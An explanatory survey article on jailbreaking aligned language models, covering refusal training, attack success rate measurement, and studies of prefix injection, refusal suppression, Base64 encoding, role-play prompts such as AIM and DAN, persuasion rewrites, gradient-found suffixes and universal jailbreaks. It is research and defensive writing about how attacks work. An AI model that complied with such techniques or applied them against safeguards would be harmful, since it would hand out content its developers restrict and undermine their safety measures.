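# Jailbreaking aligned language models: direct prompts, translation, fine-tuning and the manipulation of AI judges

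## Aligned models, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a large language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from consumer electronics, where jailbreaking a phone means removing its manufacturer's software restrictions. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many were prompts that gave the model a character to play. Academic study followed in 2023 and has grown quickly. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences in a survey of work up to August 2026.

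Jailbreaks target the refusals of aligned language models. "Alignment" has several meanings in AI research, but in the jailbreaking literature an aligned model is one that its developer has trained, after pretraining, to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the tokens before it. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it has learned to do nothing else. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that predicting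 the next token differs from being helpful, truthful and harmless.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, narrows the gap with examples. Each example i holds a user's message uᵢ and a target response aᵢ, often with a system prompt sᵢ, which is a standing instruction from whoever runs the service. Training looks for parameters θ that make the target responses likely, which means minimizing

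Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ)

over all the examples. For a sense of scale, the developers of the small open model in *Instella* (2025) used 2.3 million instruction–response pairs and went through them three times. Attackers who fine-tune a model to stop refusing minimize the same sum. Only the examples change.

The next stage is preference training. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People rank answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model's parameters towards the high-scoring ones, with a limit on how far the parameters can move so that the model can still write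 fluently. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The term "RLHF" has since come to be used more loosely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses it for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, although no new human labels were collected. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the parameters directly from the compared pairs; *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains it for newcomers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) presents models whose whole training sequence can be inspected, with public data and code for pretraining, both kinds of tuning and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

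Models learn to refuse from the same kinds of data. Suppose a developer wants a model never to reveal how a film ends. A preference pair would contain a request for the ending, a polite refusal marked as the better answer, and the ending itself marked as the worse one. Real pipelines produce such pairs in bulk. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three of its model's answers to each harmful prompt, had a second model label them, and formed a pair when they included both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer.

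The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of over 100,000 preference pairs covering writing, instruction following and safety. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training it towards them made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour. Training on refusals that the model had generated itself had neither side effect.

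Training of this kind teaches a model to refuse some requests but leaves in place what it learned in pretraining, so the film model can still reveal the endings. Refusal can fail where it conflicts with the model's other training, or where a request looks unlike anything in the safety data. Companies therefore often add safety classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful inputs or outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) described such filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

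### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, formally defines a jailbreak. Let P be a request that the aligned model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T and submits P′ = T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, finds that the response M(P′) fulfils P. The judge compares the response with P because P′ may be unrecognizable, and a response can follow P′ faithfully without fulfilling P.

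This definition covers only prompts, and Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model. But Qi and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to jailbreak a model. The wider usage is more convenient, so that a jailbreak is a change to the input, or to the model's weights (its trained parameters), that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

If someone asks the film model for an ending in plain words and gets it, the refusal training has a gap, but this isn't a jailbreak because the person didn't modify the request. Careful studies measure such failures separately by sending each request unmodified. When *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) did this with 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none.

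Baseline compliance is sometimes higher. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests on which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Many of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, did not violate the companies' policies on any sensible reading, so an attack had no justified refusal to overcome.

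The models in those studies are now outdated. Mia and colleagues report that modern models often resist straightforward harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but that this resistance does not carry over to jailbreaks. A model's responses to plain requests are therefore a poorer guide than they once were to how it handles jailbreaks.

A jailbreak is different from a factual error. Classic attacks on machine learning make a system err, for instance by altering a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. A jailbreak, as Wei and colleagues stress, brings out an ability that the model has but that its training suppresses. If the film model is jailbroken but names the wrong murderer, Wei and colleagues would still have counted the attack as a success, because they scored whether a response was on topic, not whether it was accurate.

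Prompt injection, the last related term, causes the most confusion. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model should only read or assess, such as a line in a web page telling any AI assistant to recommend a certain brand of kettle. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of these attacks, splits a model's input into a system prompt s, a user's message u and data d, which includes documents, web pages and the output of tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as content. An injection works when the model follows instructions in d. Damianakis and Psounis call this indirect injection. They also describe direct injection, in which the user's own message overrides an application's instructions.

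Mia and colleagues define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding a trusted instruction. Neither category contains the other. If a hidden instruction makes a translation tool write code, that is an injection but not a jailbreak, since no safety rule forbade the code. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection, since there is no trusted instruction to override. Some attacks are both, but Mia and colleagues count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

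*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, whereas injection research assumes a malicious third party and a benign user.

### Four kinds of access

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can access. Most people have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts, read the responses and try again, but can't see the model's internals. This is enough for direct instruction attacks, which are jailbreaks written in plain language, such as giving the model a role to play or a rule against refusing. It is also enough to translate a request into a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data, or to use a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works without rewriting on most or all requests of a forbidden kind.

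Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training examples. The company runs the training on its own machines and gives the customer access to the customized model, but keeps the weights hidden. Qi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. The only training setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data, so the attack had to rely on the uploaded examples.

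Anyone who holds the weights of a model, such as Meta's openly released Llama 2, can fine-tune it on any data or edit the weights directly without a company's cooperation. They can also compute gradients, which estimate how each small change to the input would alter the probability of a given reply. A program can use these gradients to search for effective prompts automatically. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, ran such a search on open models and found that the resulting prompts also worked on closed commercial ones. An attack is said to transfer when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. Because attacks can transfer, open weights can affect the security of models whose own weights are private.

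An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human grader. Companies and researchers use such judges widely, including to decide whether jailbreaks have worked. The operator, not the person submitting the answer, instructs the judge, which receives the answer as material to assess. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarize, retrieved documents, uploaded files and quoted text have no authority over a model. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism to enforce this rule, because instructions and data reach the model as tokens in one sequence. A submitted answer can therefore contain a prompt injection. The attacker wants a better score and may not have to overcome a refusal to get it, so it is doubtful how much these attacks share with jailbreaks beyond the mixing of instructions and data in one sequence.

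### Attack success rate

Studies of all four situations report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack achieves its goal, as decided by a person or a judge model. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a single forbidden behaviour y, as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where N is the number of test prompts, xᵢ is one of them, f(xᵢ) is the target model's response, and c equals 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Averaging over many behaviours gives the figure for a whole test set.

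Suppose a researcher applies a jailbreak to 200 requests for film endings and the model reveals 46 endings. The attack success rate is 46/200, or 23%. If the model reveals 6 endings in response to the same requests without the jailbreak, the baseline is 3% and the jailbreak adds 20 percentage points.

Two test sets supply the requests in much of this research:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has about 500 harmful instructions (520 in the version that later studies use) and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly.
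- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that involve an image.

AdvBench is still the most reused dataset among the 76 papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*.

"Attack success rate" is a slightly misleading term. As Chouldechova and colleagues explain, it usually measures the share of goals met, and an attacker may have had many tries at each goal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack with a 2% chance of working on each try therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries.

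Giving one method more attempts than another can distort a comparison between them. In one comparison from 2023, a method that took the best of 392 responses to each request scored 89% against Llama 2, while a rival allowed only one response scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the smallest Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak. They sent it each unmodified request 50 times, with the randomness of its output turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge. The requests were the same 160 that included the dating-app question, so the 83% probably overstates how readily the model produced dangerous content, but the result still shows that one attempt can't be fairly compared with fifty.

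Other evaluation choices also affect the measured attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which researchers cut off a response could change the rate by up to 30% under the simple word-matching judges of the time. Wan and colleagues obtained rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on identical outputs by changing the judge.

### Complied, refused or unclear

Early studies often sorted responses by hand into three groups. Wei and colleagues labelled a response "Bad Bot" if it was on topic for the forbidden request, "Good Bot" if the model refused, and "Unclear" otherwise. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) similarly used the labels "Bypass", "Reject" and "Unclear". Only the first group counts towards the success rate. The unclear group contains nonsense, misunderstandings and off-topic replies, such as the film model explaining how editors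 cut an ending when it was asked for one.

It can be the largest group. The results below come from 2023 models. ROT13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, Base64 is a standard way to encode data as text, and Hmong is a language spoken in southern China and Southeast Asia.

| Form of the request | Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
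| ROT13 | GPT-4 | 16% | 22% | 62% | Wei and colleagues |
| ROT13 | Claude v1.3 | 3% | 6% | 91% | Wei and colleagues |
| Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | Wei and colleagues |
| Base64 | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | Wei and colleagues |
| Hmong | GPT-4 | 29% | 5% | 67% | Yong and colleagues |

ROT13 succeeded against Claude v1.3 on only 3% of requests, but the model refused only 6%. It failed to make sense of most of the requests, so the low success rate doesn't show that it would decline those it understood. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count the unclear responses as successes and put the attack's success rate at 94%. Fourteen of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues used this kind of refusal matching, some of them alongside other judges.

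The Base64 rows show how the share of unclear responses can change as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow the encoded requests. The more capable GPT-4 could, and although it refused two thirds of them, it complied more than ten times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A large share of unclear responses is therefore a reason to repeat the test on the next model. Wei and colleagues drew the same conclusion about ROT13 in 2023, because GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in the cipher but they expected that GPT-5 might.

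## Direct prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Most rows in the table above come from a study by Wei and colleagues on why jailbreaks work. By spring 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had both updated their models against the jailbreaks they knew of. The study proposed two reasons why safety training kept failing, built new attacks from each, and measured how often the attacks worked. The success rates are now only of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but researchers still use the two explanations.

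### How the study worked

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had just released as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". The attacker had only black-box access and could not change the system prompt or edit the earlier conversation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, so the model always chose its most probable next token and no attack could succeed through random sampling.

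The main test set had 32 requests, 16 from the harmful examples in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which comes from people attacking a model on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. The companies had judged these requests unsafe and had used such examples in safety training, so they were a hard test for the attacks. With only 32 requests, each one changes an attack's success rate by about three percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

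The researchers sent each request to each model in 30 versions, one of them unmodified. They also put a harmless riddle, whose answer was "unicorn", through every attack to see whether the model could still answer an ordinary question. They then ran the three best attacks on 317 further requests. To get these, they had GPT-4 write 500 requests, then removed near-duplicates and any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak. They did not look at this second set until they had collected the data, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it. They labelled all of the roughly 5,500 responses by hand.

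### Competing objectives

The first explanation is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that puts these objectives in conflict, so that a refusal would be a poor continuation of the text or would break an instruction.

Prefix injection is the simplest example. The user makes a forbidden request and also tells the model to begin its reply with a particular phrase, one that sounds like the start of a willing answer. Suppose someone does this to the film model from earlier. The instruction about the opening is harmless in itself, and training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Now it has to continue. A language model gives a response y₁y₂…yₙ to a prompt x the probability

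p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so each token depends on the tokens already written. Refusals usually come at the very start of a reply. In ordinary text, an apology rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, so once the opening is in place a refusal becomes improbable and the film's ending becomes the likely continuation.

If this account is right, the wording of the phrase should matter. A refusal can naturally follow a neutral greeting, so a model told to open with one can obey and still refuse. Wei and colleagues tested that version as a control. On GPT-4, prefix injection worked on seven requests (22%) and the greeting on two (6%), close to the 3% for unmodified requests. That difference would be weak evidence alone, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo the count fell from nine to one. Claude v1.3 refused every request in both versions, so its results are not evidence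 for or against the explanation.

Refusal suppression gives the model rules that forbid the usual parts of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers, without dictating how the response must begin. Following these rules makes the tokens that begin a refusal less likely, so the model starts to answer instead and then tends to continue the answer. This worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4 and 16% of requests to Claude v1.3.

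As a control, the researchers inverted the rules to invite the model to apologize, and the success rate fell to zero on all three models. This shows that the mere presence of a list of rules does not cause compliance. However, this control is less neutral than the greeting, because inviting an apology makes the model more likely to refuse.

A third attack, style injection, restricts features of the writing unrelated to refusing, such as word length. It worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and 25% to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues explain this as another case of competing objectives, since a model's refusals are polished and formal and it can't easily write them in very short words. But the attack may instead have worked because its odd instructions made the prompt unlike anything in the safety data.

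### Mismatched generalization

The second explanation is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it hasn't been taught to refuse. The main example is Base64, the encoding in the earlier table. Large models learn to read it from pretraining data, but safety data probably contains few or no requests written that way, so a model can understand a Base64 request without having learned to refuse it. The Base64 attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of requests to Claude v1.3.

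In this attack the user also asked for the reply in Base64. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the reply succeeded 6% of the time, so neither half did much alone. One refusal printed in the paper suggests why. GPT-4, free to reply in English, wrote out the decoded request and then declined it. The ordinary refusal training seems to have applied once the request appeared in plain English, even in the model's own reply. Requiring an encoded reply prevents this. Wei and colleagues note that the attack resembles prefix injection, because in both, the part of the reply already written affects whether the model refuses.

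The same explanation applies to many other disguises, including ciphers, missing vowels, unusual output formats and translation into languages that were underrepresented in safety training. It also applies to requests that need no decoding. When the researchers placed the forbidden request among unrelated tasks, GPT-4 complied 44% of the time and Claude v1.3 47%. Asking for the material as an encyclopedia article worked for 38% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude.

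OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data, so the researchers could not check whether it contained any Base64, and they describe their confirmation of the two explanations as indirect. Mismatched generalization is also hard to refute, because whenever a jailbreak works, one can say that safety training failed to cover that kind of input. The two categories overlap, as the Base64 and style results show. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the specific causes as insufficiently understood. Researchers have since looked for the causes inside models with open weights. The explanations have been most useful for generating successful attacks.

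### Combinations and role-play

The most effective attacks in the study joined several methods in one prompt. Success rates on the 32 requests were as follows.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Neutral greeting as prefix | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression with rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
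| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Combination 1: prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| Combination 2: the same with style rules | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| Combination 3: the same with a request for website content | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| AIM (role-play) | 75% | 0% | 97% |

Combining methods helps partly because each one adds another chance of success. If the three methods in Combination 1 succeeded or failed independently on each request, at least one would work on GPT-4 for about 61% of requests (1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66). Combination 1 scored 56%, so it did no better than trying the three methods one after another would under that assumption. On Claude v1.3, the same calculation gives about 48%, but the combination scored 66%, so the methods do seem to have strengthened one another on that model.

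The two explanations suggest that encoding makes a request harder to recognize as forbidden, the rules make the usual wording of a refusal unlikely, and the prefix commits the model to an opening that refusals rarely follow. A model that would still refuse when faced with one of these can comply when they are combined. Prefix injection alone didn't work on Claude, perhaps because Claude immediately recognized the plain requests as forbidden, but it may have helped more when the requests were in Base64. The study didn't remove the parts one at a time, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

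Combining methods also makes a developer's task harder. Ten methods can form 1,023 combinations, and training a model to refuse each method separately may not prepare it for the combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks to test the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because the mixture lies outside what safety training covered. It reports support for this hypothesis.

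The results held on the 317 further requests. Combination 3 worked on 93% of them for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude v1.3, while Combination 2 worked on 86% and 89%. A single prompt format that works on nearly every request comes close to a universal jailbreak. On the original 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded every time for all three models, though that means up to 28 tries per request.

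AIM, a role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website, is a combination too. It gives the model an immoral character to play and asks it to start the character's answers with a fixed label, which serves as a prefix. It worked on 75% of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude's response to the harmless riddle supports this, because it refused to answer even that under AIM and so had apparently learned to reject this kind of prompt regardless of the request.

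Training of that kind stopped AIM but did not make Claude much safer overall, since Combination 2 still worked on 84% of the requests. A prompt's position also mattered. Evil Confidant, another role-play prompt from the same website, never worked on GPT-4 as a user message, but it worked on 53% of the requests when the researchers used it as the system prompt, which they did not otherwise let the attacker control.

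### Would larger models solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove either weakness. On competing objectives, they point to the formula that reinforcement learning from human feedback optimizes. For InstructGPT, it has roughly this form:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here π is the model in training and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from π₀, the model before this stage of training, and the third rewards it for still predicting passages z of pretraining text. The weights β and γ set the balance between the terms. The objective therefore trades safety off against fluency and earlier training, and it is the same for a larger model.

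The formula also shows what it would take for safety to win. If we drop the third term, the best possible model satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a prompt makes a particular refusal a million times less likely than a compliant answer under π₀. For the two to become equally likely, the refusal's reward must exceed the compliant answer's by β · ln(1,000,000), or about 14β. A large enough difference in reward can overcome the conflict, but only if the reward model scores such cases correctly and training includes enough of them. Competing objectives then seem less like an unavoidable flaw, because the outcome depends on what the safety data covers. Claude v1.3's resistance to every prefix injection attack tested is consistent with this reading. The researchers themselves suggested introducing human values earlier, during pretraining.

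They argue that scale can make mismatched generalization worse, because safety training might not cover each new ability. As with Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to understand almost all of the combination prompts, which is why those rows show 0% or 3%, while GPT-4 often complied. But the role-play prompts worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with AIM falling from 97% to 75% and Evil Confidant from 66% to zero. GPT-4 had also been through extensive safety training, so comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of size.

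The researchers conclude from this that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request encoded in it, and human reviewers would struggle to do so too. The gap between a model's capabilities and its safeguards could widen because models can help people attack them. In one test, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive words in each request so the researchers could disguise them, and the resulting prompts worked on 59% of requests to Claude v1.3.

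Work on persuasion soon seemed to support the claim about scale. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) took 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeals and expert endorsement, and trained a model to rewrite forbidden requests with each one. The rewritten requests read like ordinary messages from someone with a good reason for asking. In a first test on GPT-3.5 across 14 risk categories, logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, and threats were among the less effective.

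In the main test, one trial meant working through the 40 techniques until one succeeded. Within three trials, or up to 120 prompts per request, the attack worked on 88% of 50 requests for GPT-4, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better. However, the difference between 88% and 86% is one request, and after ten trials the attack had worked on 94% of requests for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4. It never succeeded against either of the two Claude models they tested, so the developer's choices evidently mattered more than the model's ability to follow an argument. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also finds that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them.

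### How fixed prompts age

Companies can also see the prompts that circulate publicly for jailbreaking their models. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from DAN, a popular role-play prompt. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and many combined several strategies, such as a fictional world and an order to ignore earlier instructions. More than 800 accounts contributed, most of them only once, while 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for over 100 days.

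The researchers grouped similar prompts and tested 55 from the 11 main groups on 390 forbidden questions. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 69%. But many of the questions were mild, and the model answered 41% of the full set without a jailbreak. The effect is clearer on questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The average was 67% in June and 10% in November. The model still answered about 41% of the questions when they came without a jailbreak, so its general willingness to refuse had not changed. The November version also refused a simple sum when it was placed in prompts that no longer worked, so it was rejecting the prompts themselves, as Claude v1.3 did with AIM. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard. It was brittle, because automatically rewording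 the prompts brought the average back up to between 27% and 39%.

Yong and colleagues, who mainly studied translation, reran four of the 2023 prompts on the June version of GPT-4. They used the same three labels and also set the temperature to 0, but took their requests from AdvBench. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested several of the same attacks on GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. It used a judge model and 100 harmful goals from a different benchmark, and counted a success if any of five tries worked.

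| Attack | GPT-4, spring 2023 (Wei and colleagues) | GPT-4, June 2023 version (Yong and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Luo and Han) | Claude Sonnet 4 (Luo and Han) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 32 | 520 | 100 | 100 |
| Unmodified request | 3% | 1% | 7% | 5% |
| AIM | 75% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 12% | 38% | 8% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 2.5% | 6% | 4% |
| Base64 | 34% | 0.2% | not tested | not tested |

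The columns aren't directly comparable, because success rates depend on which requests are used. In the original study, AIM scored 75% on one set of requests and 86% on the other against the same model. The change of requests might account for some of AIM's fall to 56%, but it can hardly explain why Base64 fell from a third of requests to one in 520. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added protection against Base64 and prefix injection in particular.

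By the time of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, role-play prompts had become counterproductive, with AIM, DAN and a third persona prompt each doing worse than the unmodified request on both models. On GPT-3.5, an older model in the same experiment, AIM succeeded on 2% of the goals, compared with 46% for unmodified requests and 87% for prefix injection. The model had evidently become resistant to one famous prompt but not to a simpler one.

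Refusal suppression lost effectiveness more slowly. On GPT-4o, it reached 38%, compared with 7% for unmodified requests, with five tries for each. Persuasion also still worked on GPT-4o, where it reached 41% with 80 tries per goal, compared with 11% for unmodified requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 3%, below the unmodified rate of 9%.

The highest rates came from newer prompts that disguised a request as a different kind of task. Given 36 tries, the best of these succeeded on 98% of the goals for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. Mismatched generalization would predict this result. The models remained vulnerable to unfamiliar forms even after developers had covered the well-known prompts.

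Neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 is close to the best models available now. Luo and Han also made pilot runs on the strongest proprietary models and found success rates near zero, so they left those models out of the main comparison. They give no figures, and they attribute the result to the companies' extensive internal safety mechanisms. We therefore can't tell from the low rates whether the models had learned to refuse or whether safety classifiers around them blocked the attacks.

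### Models that reason about a safety policy

Luo and Han switched off reasoning in the models they tested, which leaves out an important change since 2023. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to use those steps for safety. The company trains its o-series models on the text of its safety policies, then trains them to work out which policies apply to a request before answering.

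In principle, this is a form of safety-capability parity. A model that can decode a disguised request can also check the decoded version against the policy, so the ability that made it vulnerable also helps to protect it. GPT-4 did something similar by accident when it wrote out a Base64 request in English and then refused. OpenAI called the o1 models its most robust to date and reported substantial improvements on the hardest of its own jailbreak tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, the company's own tests also placed o1 ahead of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests while still accepting legitimate ones.

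It is less clear that the reasoning itself produces the improvement. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Before any visible reasoning began, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). The researchers also cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model answer from there. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

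Ri and colleagues then compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome either way, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models complied more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The models were small, and the study used hard harmful requests and did not focus on jailbreaks, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's results for o1. But it suggests another explanation for them, that training on the policy may change a model's first reaction to a request and the written reasoning may add less than it appears to.

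Wei and colleagues also use parity to mean that an outside filter must be as capable as the model it guards. Later evidence is less favourable to this claim. Luo and Han used two small guard models, totalling about 7 billion parameters, to screen prompts before they reached larger models. The guards cut the success of five strong attacks by an average of 87% on two older models. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cuts were 90% and 85%, although the quality score for ordinary answers fell by 6% and 10%. Modest filters can evidently stop most known attacks. But Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against unguarded models, and an attacker who knows about a filter can look for a format that only the larger model can read.

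## Universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one

Safeguards can be worth having even if some jailbreaks get past them, because many people who want to misuse a model will give up or fail when a working attack takes an expert days to find. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how much time or money it takes to find a jailbreak, focusing on universal ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies describes universal jailbreaks as recipes for consistently getting harmful, accurate information. Consistency matters most for projects that need many exchanges with a model.

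### Four kinds of generality

A jailbreak is normally called "universal" if it works on a wide range of requests. It can also work across models, keep working over time, and leave much of the model's ability intact. An attack can have any of these properties without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that an attack works across requests, researchers must run it unchanged on requests that were not used to design it, as Wei and colleagues did with 317 further requests. Researchers must also decide beforehand what success rate counts as universal, and state which kinds of request the claim covers. A jailbreak that makes the film model reveal the ending of any thriller might fail on comedies. Most of the results below apply within one domain, such as biology or hacking.

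To show that a jailbreak transfers, an attacker has to test it on a model they didn't use to develop it. If they try 100 prompts on a second model and report the best one, they have searched for a new jailbreak on that model and shown little about transfer.

To find out whether an attack lasts, researchers have to rerun it as the company updates its model and safeguards. Shen and colleagues did this with public prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But a fix may be narrow. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after a reported jailbreak led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.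 That figure covers only the one technique, and a variation on it might get past the classifier more often.

Attack success rates often don't measure how much of its ability a model keeps when it is jailbroken. Testing this requires asking the model questions with known answers, both with and without the jailbreak.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

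### Transfer from open models to closed ones

The best-known evidence for transfer is the 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, whose gradient search on open models produced prompts that sometimes worked on closed ones. Their program added a string of tokens to the end of a forbidden request and repeatedly replaced tokens in that string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Prefix injection seeks the same opening by asking the model for it. The program optimized each string against many requests and several models at once so that it wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one request or model. In later work, Mia and colleagues list poor transfer to strongly aligned models among the common weaknesses of attacks that refine or disguise a user's prompt. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly because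 companies patch widely circulated ones. In their experience, the underlying mechanism transfers once an attacker has put it in a new form.

### Hours of expert work

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work with leading AI companies. They act as attackers, trying to get answers that violate a company's policies, and time how long it takes. They then report what they find so that the company can fix it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with an accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

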